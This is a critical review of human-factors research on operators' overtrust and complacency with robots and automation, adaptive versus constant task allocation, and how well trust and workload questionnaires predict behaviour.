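Seeing a robot fail may also have little effect on people's behaviour when the circumstances change. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided each participant to a room. Artificial smoke and fire alarms then simulated an emergency, and the participant had to choose whether to follow the robot out. All 26 did, although it had guided half of them poorly minutes before.

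Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) gives more detail on the procedure, which involved 42 volunteers, most of them college students. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before it reached the right one. When the volunteers came out into the smoke, the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

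The robot's mistakes had no visible effect on whether people followed it, but following it was not necessarily overtrust. The smoke was in the hallway that led back to the entrance, so another exit could have seemed sensible whoever suggested it. A robot that takes a wrong turn on the way to a meeting may also still be able to guide people to an exit. The follow-up studies are better evidence of overtrust. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people still did not leave safely the way they had come in. Those studies were exploratory, and participants may have suspected that the fire was not real.

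The researchers suggested that people under time pressure had come to see the robot as an authority figure. They contrasted the result with earlier simulation research, which had no realistic emergency and in which people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. If urgency explains the difference, an operator's willingness to take over from a robot in a calm experiment may not predict what they would do in a burning building. But the volunteers were following directions and had no control over the robot, so the experiment did not directly test how they would have divided the work with it.

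### Trust when reliability changes

In the experiments above, trust fell after an obvious failure, but a gradual change in reliability is harder to notice. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, recruited 80 people online to judge whether images contained more orange or more blue pixels. The task was hard because the split was 51 to 49. An automated assistant recommended an answer on each trial, and participants learned the right answer afterward. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the assistant's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants rated their trust in the assistant and their self-confidence every ten trials.

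Holland and Neyedli expected trust to follow reliability, but the ratings did not change reliably from block to block in either group. People who started with the perfect assistant trusted it more throughout, even as it became no better than a coin toss and they were told after every trial whether it had been right. Self-confidence did not change either. In one passage of their discussion, Holland and Neyedli write that trust fell in both groups, which does not match their statistical results.

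Performance rose and fell with the assistant's reliability, more strongly in the group that began with the perfect assistant. This does not by itself show complacency, as Holland and Neyedli suggest, because anyone who gives some weight to the recommendations will do better when the recommendations are better. Showing that people relied on the assistant too much would require knowing how well they judged the images alone, and the experiment had no trials without the assistant. The results on trust are more relevant to task allocation. An operator who first uses a robot in easy conditions may form a high opinion of it and keep that opinion in harder ones, even with feedback. It is unclear how far judgments about coloured pixels generalise to robots.

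It also matters whether people can tell which machine they are dealing with. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, had students classify shapes as closer to a circle or to an ellipse, with suggestions from an automated aid. In the first experiment, 36 students worked in separate sessions without help, with an aid that was right 82% of the time, and with one that was right 50% of the time. In the second, the experimenters mixed aids of different reliability at random. Performance then depended less on the aid's reliability and more on whether each suggestion was right. People need repeated experience with one machine to learn how good it is, and they may not get that from a robot whose performance changes from corridor to corridor.

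Zhang and colleagues excluded four of the 36 students from the first analysis because they answered correctly less than half the time on hard shapes when the better aid was wrong. The researchers took this as a sign that the students weren't engaged in the task. But people who follow a usually reliable aid without thinking would show the same pattern, so the exclusion may have removed the most complacent participants.

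What people hear about a machine beforehand also affects how reliable they think it is. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, who told three groups in a simulated warehouse that the automation was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, when it was 75% reliable for everyone. The groups told 60% and 75% underestimated its reliability, and the group told 90% came closest to the true figure. Better estimates may not lead to better monitoring, though. In another experiment they cite, by Merritt and others, how people adjusted their trust as an aid's reliability changed did not significantly predict whether they caught its failures.

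### Student participants and frequent failures

Many participants in these experiments were students, and Singh and colleagues specify that theirs were not pilots. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that both novices and experts show complacency, and that simple practice does not remove it. The choice of participants therefore matters less for whether complacency exists than for how often it occurs. A pilot could lose far more than a student by missing a gauge. Professionals also know from experience which moments are dangerous, and may check rarely in general but closely at those moments. An average detection rate from students does not show how a rescue worker would watch a robot beside a stairwell.

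Researchers make automation fail often in laboratory experiments because a dozen failures per person give far more information than one for the same money. If the machine fails once per session, the researcher learns only whether each person noticed that failure. Detecting a difference between 50% of people noticing it in one condition and 75% in another would then take about 58 people per condition, by the usual standards of an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false positive.

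Frequent failures probably make people look more vigilant than they would be at work. Reichenbach and colleagues found that a single failure increased checking, and someone who meets a failure every few minutes is constantly reminded that the automation can fail. Molloy and Parasuraman's result with a single failure supports this, although their sessions were also short. But an optimal observer would also check less when failures are very rare. Low reliability is another problem. Zhang and colleagues cite a threshold of roughly 70 to 75%, below which an aid may be worse than none. An aid that is right half the time is well below that, and few employers would knowingly install one, so we can learn little about why people overtrust good machines from how they behave with such an aid.

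Newer experiments use tasks that look more like operators' jobs. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) uses a simulated drone that must avoid collisions to examine how the kind of error an aid tends to make affects trust and dependence. *How Multi-Tasking Ability Impacts Performance, Workload, Situation Awareness, Stress and Trust* (2026) uses simulated air traffic to examine whether the benefits and drawbacks of supervising imperfect automation depend on how well a person multitasks. However, realistic tasks do not make up for short exposure. The longest sessions in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment lasted two hours, whereas an operator may work with the same robot for months before being asked how they would like to divide the work.

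## Experiments comparing constant and adaptive allocation

In the monitoring experiments, the software handled the gauges throughout. Other researchers have changed the division of work partway through a task and measured performance, workload and situation awareness. Their results mostly favour adaptive allocation. But their comparison conditions vary considerably, and few experiments include one in which the machine does the whole job, the arrangement a very confident operator might choose.

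An adaptive system can return a task to an operator who has stopped watching it, which makes the operator busier, or take a task from an operator who has too much to do.

### What can trigger a change

An adaptive system needs a rule for when to change the allocation. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) list five kinds in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*. One kind relies on a model of the operator. Researchers predict when people in general will do badly, and the software changes the allocation at that moment for everyone, regardless of how a particular operator is doing. For example, if people tend to stop checking the search robot after 20 minutes, the software could hand them the joypad at minute 20.

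A critical event can also trigger the change. For example, when an aircraft begins a weapon delivery, software might switch on all its defences. This works only for events the designer foresaw, and it does not account for how the operator is coping either.

Other rules respond to the operator. The software can act when performance falls below a threshold, or when bodily signals such as heart rate suggest a high workload. Performance is easier to interpret, but some harm may have been done by the time it falls. Bodily signals may give earlier warning, though heart rate can also rise from physical exertion. Hybrid rules combine several kinds of information. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, mentions recent systems that switch only when performance drops and workload is high at the same time, to avoid switching too often.

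### Handing a task back to the operator

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested the first direction in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. Participants did the gauge, tracking and fuel tasks of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery over three 30-minute sessions. For the control groups, software monitored the gauges throughout. In one adaptive group, every participant took over the gauges for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session. In the other, participants took over only if their earlier monitoring had missed a set criterion. The software then resumed monitoring.

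All the groups detected few of the software's failures during the first 40 minutes. After the 10 minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups detected significantly more once the software was doing the task again.

The experiment does not show why. Working the gauges by hand may have reminded people what a malfunction looks like or how often one occurs, or it may have broken a habit of not looking. The explanation matters to designers because, if people needed reminding that malfunctions happen, staging a failure might work as well as handing them the task. One early failure was enough to make participants in Reichenbach and colleagues' study check more. But if people needed practice, they would have to do the task by hand.

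A fixed schedule produced the benefit without any measurement of the individual operator. This is similar to Bainbridge's suggestion of a short manual period in every shift. The operator has to do three tasks instead of two for 10 minutes, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a missed failure would be.

### Taking work off a busy operator

In the main experiment of Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, sixteen young adults supervised a simulated drone and a simulated ground vehicle in five-minute missions. They had six seconds to identify each of the drone's 20 targets. They also had to restart or reroute the ground vehicle at seven stops and answer the radio when they heard their own call sign. To test whether they noticed changes in the situation, they had to press a key whenever an icon on the map jumped to a new position. In a preliminary experiment without automation,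 people had noticed only 35% of such changes, and 13% of those that coincided with a flashing signal from the ground vehicle.

The automated aid identified the drone's targets. It never came on in the manual condition, and it came on halfway through every mission in the static condition. In the adaptive condition, it came on halfway through only if the participant had detected fewer than half of the first four icon changes.

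| | Manual | Static aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon changes noticed, second half of mission | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly, second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Time to answer own call sign, second half | 1.51 s | 1.48 s | 1.27 s |
| Workload rating for the mission (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The adaptive aid did better than the static aid on every measure, but the difference in situation awareness was not statistically reliable. The measure of situation awareness was coarse, with only two questions in the second half of each mission. The researchers reported a gain in noticed changes of 54% in their results and 34% in their discussion. The detection rates give a gain of about 35%.

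It is unclear why the adaptive aid produced a gain over the static aid. Each person flew four missions in the adaptive condition, and the aid came on in 60 of the 64 missions, including all those with a hard communications task. It came on at the same point as in the static condition, with the same kind of announcement, and stayed on to the end. The two conditions were therefore nearly identical for the participants. The researchers also found the same pattern after excluding the people who had not received the aid. In that comparison the aid did the same thing in both conditions, so timing the help to the individual can't explain the difference. The difference may be due to chance or to some unreported feature of the conditions.

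In an easier mission, the researchers also compared the 13 people who triggered the aid with the three who did well enough not to. The two groups scored alike in the second half, which the researchers took as a sign that the aid had improved the weaker performers' scores. Some of that improvement would probably have happened without the aid, because people selected for a poor score on four icon changes tend to do better on the next four.

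The static condition in the 2009 experiment was not constant allocation in the usual sense either, because the division of work changed halfway through. A preset change like this was classed as adaptive in the 1996 experiment but as static in the 2009 one. In 2009, allocation stayed constant only for people who did everything by hand. The firmest result is that people with a well-chosen aid did much better than people with none.

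Heard, Fortune and Adams (2020), in *SAHRTA*, used bodily signals instead. They spread the four tasks of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery around a room, so participants had to walk between screens. Every five seconds the software estimated the person's workload from heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. It also predicted their performance a minute ahead on a scale from 0 to 1. If the prediction fell below 0.70, or three estimates in a row showed overload, the software took over the tasks the person was not working on. It gave them back when the prediction rose above 0.85 or three estimates in a row showed too little load. The gap between the two thresholds kept the allocation from flipping back and forth.

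The system helped mainly in the busiest periods, when the combined performance score averaged 0.56 without adaptation and 0.77 when the software took over tasks. The score was 0.72 when the software left the division of work alone and only changed how people did their tasks, for instance by letting them retune the radio by speaking instead of walking over to click on a screen. Much of the benefit may therefore be available without reallocating tasks. Oddly, the score was only 0.66 when the software did both.

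Participants also rated their workload lower in busy periods when the system was on (15.2 with the system and 18.7 without, on a scale from 6 to 30). Their ratings in normal periods were the same, and their NASA Task Load Index scores after the session did not differ (60.2 with the system and 60.0 without). The researchers had hoped that returning the tracking task would give people more to do in quiet periods, but estimated workload there rose only from 9.8 to 10.6 out of a possible 62.

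In this pilot study, ten people worked without adaptation and eight were split among the three adaptive conditions, so most of the comparisons are descriptive. The comparison group was also at a disadvantage because its tracking task followed a preset schedule that was automatic in the quiet periods and manual in the busy ones, the least helpful arrangement. Constant automation of the tracking task might have come much closer to the adaptive system's performance in the busy periods.

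Later work from an overlapping group replaced the fixed rules with learned ones. In *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration Through Off-Policy Evaluation*, Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) trained software on records of nine earlier participants to choose which task to automate. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to prefer actions that earn a high score under criteria set by its designers. Nineteen new participants each did one session with a rule-based system, which automated a task when the person seemed overloaded, and one with a learned system. For some participants, the learned system kept learning during the session.

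Both kinds of system were adaptive, so the experiment compared ways of adapting and did not test constant allocation. The results were mixed. With the learned system, people tracked more accurately than with the rules (an average error of 24.1 pixels against 26.2) and responded faster to faulty gauges and lights (9.1 seconds against 12.4). But the fuel task failed 10.2% of the time with the learned system and 5.4% with the rules. Fuel levels drift slowly, and Singh and colleagues suggest that adaptive software may struggle with tasks that need persistent attention when other tasks compete for it. The system that kept learning did best on the radio task, with failures on 18% of messages against 24% for the rules, but with it people responded most slowly to the gauges and rated their workload highest.

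The learned system got the best results on the gauges while automating them least often, so the timing of automation seems to matter more than the amount.

All of these systems give the operator more help when the operator is busiest, which is also when the operator has least time to check it. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser did not analyse target identification after the aid had taken it over, so their results do not show how a wrong identification would have affected performance. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment by Rovira and others in which people chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy unit, with help from an aid that was right 80% or 60% of the time. When the aid recommended choices and was wrong, people's accuracy fell drastically, especially with the more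 reliable aid. When it only listed information such as distances, its mistakes did not cause such a drop. A system that takes over information-gathering in a busy spell is therefore safer than one that takes over decisions, unless the decisions are nearly always right.

### When the operator and the software can both switch

The search-robot experiments in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* are closer to the question of who should drive. The switching software compared the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed that an ideal planner would reach on the same map without noise or unexpected obstacles. It smoothed the gap over time:

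smoothed gap now = 0.06 × gap now + 0.94 × smoothed gap before

A smoothed gap of about 0.07 metres per second counted as large. If the robot has been driving perfectly and then gets stuck, the gap jumps to its maximum of 0.1. The smoothed gap after n updates is then 0.1 × (1 − 0.94ⁿ), which passes 0.07 at the 20th update, so a brief hesitation does not produce a large smoothed gap.

The researchers based the threshold on when operators in an earlier experiment had chosen to switch. A first version that switched whenever the smoothed gap crossed this threshold still switched far too often in a pilot test. The final version used more graded rules and did not switch while the robot was reversing, because the researchers assumed that whoever was driving was getting it out of trouble.

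They then ran two experiments, one with a simulated robot and one with a real robot searching part of a university building for stuffed animals that stood in for victims.

| Who could change the driver | Time to finish | NASA-TLX | Changes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot, 16 people | | | |
| Operator only | 418.5 s | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Software only | 392.3 s | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| Both | 374.2 s | 33.2 | 13.6 |
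| Real robot, 12 people | | | |
| Nobody (operator always drove) | 366.3 s | 38.9 | none |
| Operator only | 327.9 s | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| Both | 349.5 s | 29.9 | 15.1 |

Practice may explain much of the gain from letting the software switch in the simulated runs, because the same people had done the operator-only runs in the same arena seven months earlier. When both the operator and the software could switch, the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches on average, and it made none for four of the 16 people. One or two extra switches are unlikely to have saved 44 seconds by themselves.

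The software-only runs are more informative because operators could not use any skill at switching they had picked up. Three switches per run were enough for a good time, which suggests that many of the ten or more they made when they had the choice were unnecessary. But practice at driving and at the second task could still have helped them.

The real-robot experiment removed most of the practice problem by rotating the order of the conditions. Operators finished about 38 seconds sooner and reported less workload when they could hand over the driving (adaptable allocation) than when they always drove by hand (constant allocation). Letting the software switch as well brought no further benefit. The average time in that condition fell between the other two and did not differ reliably from either.

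The researchers blame conflicts over control. The software was designed on the assumption that the driver would follow the planner's route. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or struggled to get past a box in a doorway, and the software treated this as poor performance and switched control. When both the software and the operator could switch, the software made an average of 3.4 changes per run. These runs had six more changes than the operator-only runs, so the operators made 2.6 more changes than when only they could switch. Some of those were probably operators taking the joypad back.

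Runs in which the software changed control more often took longer (a correlation of 0.68 across the 12 people). The changes may have slowed people down, but a run that was going badly would also have given the software more reasons to step in. The total number of control changes was not similarly related to finishing time. How often control changes seems to matter less than whether the person driving wants it to change.

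### What a change costs

The loss of 0.5 points per handover in the example of the 20 hard segments was an assumption, and none of these experiments measured the actual loss. Their results all combine the benefit of having a better driver with the loss from the handover. Researchers could separate the two by changing the driver when the robot and the person are equally good and measuring how much time or accuracy is lost. Without that measurement, it is hard to say how large the benefit of a better driver must be to outweigh the loss.

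There is indirect evidence that changing the task allocation can burden operators. Heard and colleagues cite work on air traffic control in which frequent switching could create a "yo-yo effect" that raises workload. They compare the problem to tuning a control system. If the software changes the allocation too often, the operator must keep working out who is doing what, but if it considers a change only every five minutes, someone may be overloaded for nearly that long before getting help.

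Even quick adaptive systems respond with a delay. The software estimated workload from the last 30 seconds of signals and needed three overload estimates, five seconds apart, before it acted. A 20-second burst of work on the second laptop could end before the software responded, unless the performance prediction had already triggered a change. The operator would get help during the quiet period that followed, and would also have to spend effort on a handover.

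The burden on operators also depends on what triggers the automation. Johnson reports that in experiments by Sauer and colleagues, automation that responded to falling performance sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety, compared with automation that responded to events or to the operator's own choice. One explanation she gives is that people worry about the machine taking over when they falter. In the 2009 ratings, by contrast, workload was lowest when the aid depended on performance, but that aid took over a chore and hardly ever came on at an unexpected time.

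Workload may also lag behind the task, so that people still feel and perform as if they were busy after a busy period ends. If so, a system that raises and lowers the load could leave people worse off than a constant moderate load. The seven periods in Heard and colleagues' experiment included every transition between light, normal and heavy load, which might have shown such a lag. But all participants went through the periods in the same order, and the published results are averaged by load level, so they don't show the effect of the preceding period.

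A preference for a steady load does not necessarily favor constant allocation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that driving takes 50% of an operator's attention and the second laptop takes 20% in quiet spells and 70% in bursts. If the operator always drives, the load is 70% in quiet spells and an unmanageable 120% in bursts. If the robot drives only during bursts, the load stays at 70%. If the robot always drives, the load varies between 20% and 70%. Adaptive allocation therefore gives the steadiest load, and constant allocation to the robot gives the lightest. The choice between them depends on how well the robot drives and on whether an operator with little to do keeps watching it.

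### Where adaptive allocation wins, ties or loses

Johnson's meta-analysis of 35 experiments and quasi-experiments on adaptive automation, published between 2000 and 2025, is the broadest attempt to combine the evidence. She reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. Adaptive systems did better on task performance (0.35, 95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.60), on safety, which includes situation awareness and recovery from failures (0.30, 0.05 to 0.55), and on workload (0.50, 0.25 to 0.75). If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.35 means that the average person with the adaptive system does better than about 64% of people without it.

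The sizes of these effects are best treated as rough, although their direction agrees with the experiments above. The comparison groups mix constant automation with fully manual work, so part of the advantage may come from having automation at all, as in 2009. The adaptive groups mix systems that switch automatically with systems that the operator switches. Johnson promises standard measures of how much the studies disagreed but does not report them, and she does not list the 35 studies, so nobody can recalculate the result. The three confidence intervals also have exactly the same width, which is surprising because the outcomes presumably came from different numbers of studies.

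Her account of the conditions is more useful, though it also lacks figures for the separate groups. The gains were largest in demanding settings with a high and uneven load, such as supervising military drones. The arrangements often performed about equally well when the load was light or the automation already coped well. Sauer and colleagues found no clear benefit of one mode over another for the main task in a low-stress setting. Systems that responded to the operator's state did best, while those that responded to performance had the worst and least consistent results.

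Adaptive allocation can also perform worse than a constant scheme when one party is better at every moment. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2026) unintentionally gives an example. Its software assigns each robot failure to a remote or an on-site operator, based on how capable each person is, how urgent the failure is and how much of the repair time each has already carried. In simulation, the pair fixed 95% of failures in time with this method, against 78% with random allocation. In a user study with a nursing robot, the method also reduced the robot's idle time and spread the work more evenly than random allocation did.

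Random allocation is a weak baseline, however. In the simulation, the person on the spot always needed between 10 and 50 seconds. The time limit was 100 seconds divided by one plus the urgency, which ranged from 0 to 1, so the limit was never below 50 seconds and that person always finished in time. A constant rule that sent them every failure would have scored 100%, but it would have constantly interrupted one person while the other did nothing. The adaptive method gave up some success to share the work, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what else the person on the spot has to do.

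The two experiments with the Birmingham robots also lacked a condition in which the robot always drove. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* reports that in the group's earlier experiment, letting operators switch control gave better results in various circumstances than constant manual driving or constant autonomy. But the simulated course favoured switching, because the laser noise that impaired the robot and the cards that distracted the operator came at separate points, so one of the two could always drive well. In a damaged building, both could be impaired at once.

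## What questionnaires on trust, complacency and workload can show

Asking operators is the only direct way to learn which allocation they prefer, and studies that do so usually ask about trust and workload too. A questionnaire records what people notice about themselves and are willing to report. They can probably report whether a task felt tiring more accurately than how often they glanced at the robot's camera, because few people count their glances. A good questionnaire must give consistent results and measure what it is supposed to measure. Someone might give the same answers about robots every month even if those answers are unrelated to how they supervise one.

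### Measuring a tendency towards complacency

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in *Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, distinguished complacent behaviour from complacency potential, an attitude that may lead to such behaviour when the operator is also busy, tired or new to the equipment. To measure this attitude, they developed the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale. They wrote 100 statements, and four readers who knew aviation incident reports chose 20, including four fillers. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, so the 16 scored statements give a total between 16 and 80. The 139 students who first completed the scale averaged 57.7.

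The statements concern everyday machines. Respondents say, for example, whether they would choose computer-aided laser surgery over manual surgery for a tumour, feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a bank teller, or worry about a faulty cruise control when they pass a police speed trap. Singh and colleagues used factor analysis to group statements that people tend to answer alike. They labelled the five resulting groups confidence, reliance, trust, safety and general attitudes to automation. Most of the statements are about how good or safe machines are, and hardly any are about checking them.

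Singh and colleagues reported high consistency. When 44 of the students answered again three months later, the stability coefficient was 0.87. Alpha, an index of how well the statements in a scale go together, was 0.90 out of a possible 1. But that alpha does not fit their own factor analysis, in which the largest factor explained as much variation as 3.05 of the 16 statements would. With that result, alpha cannot exceed 16/15 × (1 − 1/3.05), or about 0.72. Merritt and colleagues later gave 475 people the 12 statements they could obtain and found an alpha of 0.74 for all 12 together, and between 0.34 and 0.71 for the four groups of statements other than general attitudes. Neither the original grouping nor a single overall score fitted their data well.

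The evidence that questionnaire scores predict monitoring is weak. Singh (1993), in *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, tested 24 people who were not pilots on the tracking, fuel and gauge tasks. Among those with high scores, complacency potential correlated at −0.42 with the rate at which they detected the software's failures. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and squaring this one gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, about 18%. If half of the participants, 12 people, counted as high scorers, the plausible range for the correlation would be about −0.80 to +0.20, which includes no relationship.

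*Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes a later experiment in which Prinzel and others had 40 students do similar tasks in two 40-minute sessions. Students who scored above the median on the scale monitored the automation worse than the rest, but they also did worse at tracking, which they did by hand. Complacency should not have that effect, since a complacent operator shifts attention from the machine to the manual work. The scores also correlated at 0.71 with a questionnaire on everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs, and at 0.60 with one on proneness to boredom. High scorers may have been less attentive in general, whatever they thought of machines.

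Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new statements about automation in general. Five are about using it to ease the load, such as that it makes sense to hand over a task when one is busy. The other five are about monitoring, such as that constantly checking a machine is a waste of time. Answers to the two sets had a correlation of only 0.14, so someone who would gladly let the robot do all the driving may still intend to watch it closely. The older scale had a correlation of 0.54 with the answers about easing the load and 0.05 with those about monitoring, so it seems to measure willingness to use machines much more than willingness to stop checking them.

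To see whether the new scale predicted complacency, Merritt and colleagues asked the same people to imagine being very busy in five situations, such as riding in a self-driving car, and to say how often they would check the automation. People who scored higher on the monitoring statements said they would check less (a correlation of −0.38). The older scale and the easing-the-load statements predicted almost nothing. But in responding to the monitoring statements and the imagined situations, people answered nearly the same question twice within a few minutes. Someone who has just agreed that checking is a waste of time is unlikely to promise constant checking. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether these people would really look less often, and Merritt and colleagues recommend using eye tracking to find out.

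One difficulty with choosing supervisors by questionnaire is that a trait that reduces complacency may cause other problems. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, examined people's confidence in their own monitoring. This confidence reduced the potential for complacency, but it also limited how people used automation to manage their workload and increased other hazardous states, a category that includes daydreaming and focusing too narrowly on one thing.

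### Stated trust and actual use among 17 aviators

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) compared what 17 US Army aviators said about automation with how they used it. The aviators averaged about 2,200 flight hours. At the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, they did the gauge, radio, tracking and fuel tasks of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery all at once. They could turn on automation for any task at any time, and a prompt suggested turning it on if their performance on a task fell below a threshold.

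Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, two with automation set to 70% accuracy and two with it set to 90%. Before the trials, the aviators answered six questions about their general tendency to trust automation. After each trial, they answered twelve questions about their trust in the automation they had just used.

Aviators who generally tended to trust automation more gave higher trust ratings after the trials. But neither questionnaire predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they switched it on unprompted or whether they followed the prompts. Use also did not differ reliably between 70% and 90% accuracy.

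The task and the workload did predict whether aviators used the automation. Across 68 trials, four for each of the 17 aviators, they switched it on unprompted for the fuel task in 59 and for tracking in 51, but for the radio in only 25 and for the gauges in 24. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they rated their workload as high. Their workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Automation tended to stay on longer when aviators switched it on unprompted than when they followed a prompt.

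Ranes and colleagues call this a gap between belief and behaviour. Part of this gap may arise because the aviators gave one set of trust ratings per trial for automation that covered four tasks. An overall rating cannot explain why the same person automates the fuel task but handles the radio manually. The study also did not measure self-confidence. In Lee and Moray's model, use depends on trust minus self-confidence, so two aviators with equal trust should behave differently if one is much better at tracking by hand. The lack of a link between trust and use is therefore not good evidence against that model.

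The small sample is another reason for caution. General trust is a property of a person, so the test of whether it predicts use has only 17 independent cases, however many trials each person completes. In a simple comparison of 17 people, a true correlation would have to be about 0.63 to have an 80% chance of being statistically significant. Even an observed correlation of exactly zero would be consistent with a true one of nearly 0.5 in either direction. The study gives good reason not to use trust scores in place of observing what people do, but it does not show that trust has no effect. Ranes and colleagues mention the small sample, the narrow range of accuracy and the simplicity of the simulation compared with real flying.

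Using automation 10% more was associated with a 1.06-point higher task score, but not with lower rated workload. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators still felt responsible for supervising the automation. Another possible explanation is that the aviators chose when to use it. They followed prompts more often when they were busy, so the automation would have been on during the hardest moments, which could hide any relief it gave. To test this, an experimenter would have to switch the automation on and off at times unrelated to workload.

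### Why performance and rated workload can move apart

People can perform better even when their workload feels no lighter, or feels heavier. Wickens and Yeh (1988), in *Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload*, explain this with a model in which attention consists of several resources rather than one. For instance, two visual tasks interfere with each other more than a visual task and an auditory one do.

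According to their theory, performance depends on how much of these resources a person invests, how efficiently the person uses them, and how much the tasks compete for them. Rated workload rises with the amount invested and with the demands on working memory, which holds information in mind for immediate use. Ratings and performance therefore depend on overlapping but different factors. For example, investing more effort improves performance but also makes the work feel harder.

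The three experiments in Yeh and Wickens (1984), *Why Do Performance and Subjective Workload Measures Dissociate?*, supported the paper's theory of why the two measures diverge. Workload ratings depended more than performance did on how many tasks people were doing at once, and less on competition between the tasks. Factors that made people invest more resources improved their performance and raised their workload ratings.

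This could mislead a researcher studying the search robot. Suppose the operator drives with a joypad and types replies on the second laptop, so both tasks need the hands. If the operator can speak the replies instead, the tasks compete less and performance should improve, but the operator still has two tasks, so the workload rating may hardly change. Now suppose the researcher offers a bonus for finding the victim quickly. The operator tries harder, finds the victim sooner and rates the work as more demanding. Someone who saw only the ratings would conclude that the spoken replies made little difference and that the bonus made things worse.

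The theory also suggests why adaptive allocation might feel harder than it is. An operator whose robot sometimes hands back control has to remember who is driving and has driving as an extra task, while an operator whose robot always drives does not. Operators could then rate constant allocation more favourably even if they found the victim sooner with adaptive allocation. Yeh and Wickens did not test this prediction on task allocation, and the workload ratings in the experiments on changing allocation mostly favoured the arrangements that changed.

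### The preference-performance gap

A preference-performance gap occurs when people favour the arrangement under which they do worse or carry more workload. In 1995, Andre and Wickens collected cases in which users preferred the design that served them worse. The work on ratings suggests this can happen because people feel their own effort directly but often have only a rough idea of how well they did. If the arrangement under which they perform better also demands more effort, someone who goes by how the work felt will choose the other one.

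This explanation covers only people who prefer the arrangement that felt easier. People who prefer an arrangement they rated as more demanding must have another reason, such as wanting control or enjoying the driving.

An operator may reasonably prefer the lower-scoring arrangement if it makes a shift calmer and adds only a few seconds to a search exercise, but not if those seconds matter to someone trapped in the building. Which arrangement is better depends on how much the measured performance matters, and that cannot be determined from the scores alone.

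Group averages can also suggest a mismatch between preference and performance that no individual has. In an invented example, 20 people try both constant and adaptive allocation. Twelve score 3 points higher with constant allocation and prefer it. The other eight score 17 points higher with adaptive allocation and prefer that. All 20 prefer the allocation they score higher with, but the group results make it look as though most people prefer the worse one, because the majority prefers constant allocation while the average score is 5 points higher with adaptive allocation, since (8 × 17 − 12 × 3) ÷ 20 = 5. A researcher therefore has to compare each person's preference with that person's own scores.

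### How to read a preference result

Preference results can depend on the exact question, since the same person can give different answers to "Which did you like best?", "Which would you want at work?" and "Which gave the best results?" The alternatives also matter, because a preference for constant allocation can mean that the robot always drives or that the operator does. Any trust rating should cover the difficult parts of the task specifically.

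Questionnaire results can depend on when participants answer. Heard and colleagues' participants rated their workload lower with the adaptive system during busy periods, but not at the end of the session. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, trust recovered slowly after a failure, so a questionnaire given just after a failure could show a different level of trust in the same machine than one given 20 diagnoses later.

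Experience also affects questionnaire answers. Ranes and colleagues' aviators used the automation for about 20 minutes in total, which is enough to form an impression but probably not enough to learn how it behaves in rare conditions. Operators may also prefer the last arrangement they try because practice has made them feel more competent. Rotating the order deals with this practice effect but does not make up for a short trial, because an arrangement that takes effort to learn may be least attractive in the first half hour.

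An operator's preference also depends on the failures they noticed, which may be fewer than the robot made. Researchers can ask participants how many failures they noticed and compare the answers with the log.

Participants who were not told their own scores may prefer the worse arrangement because they guessed wrongly about which one worked better. Feedback may not be enough to correct the guess. Holland and Neyedli's participants learned the right answer after every trial, yet their trust ratings barely changed. Researchers can check for a wrong guess by asking people which arrangement they think gave them the better result, as well as which they prefer. People who name the wrong one are mistaken about their performance, possibly because of overtrust. People who name the right one but still prefer the other have a different reason, which the researcher can ask about.

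## Studies that asked operators which allocation they prefer

Researchers could test whether overtrust makes people prefer constant allocation by raising or lowering their confidence in a robot, having them work under both a constant and an adaptive scheme, and asking which they prefer. None of the experiments below did this, although such an experiment may exist. They asked people what they preferred and sometimes measured trust, but a participant cited trust as the reason for rejecting a more flexible scheme in only one experiment.

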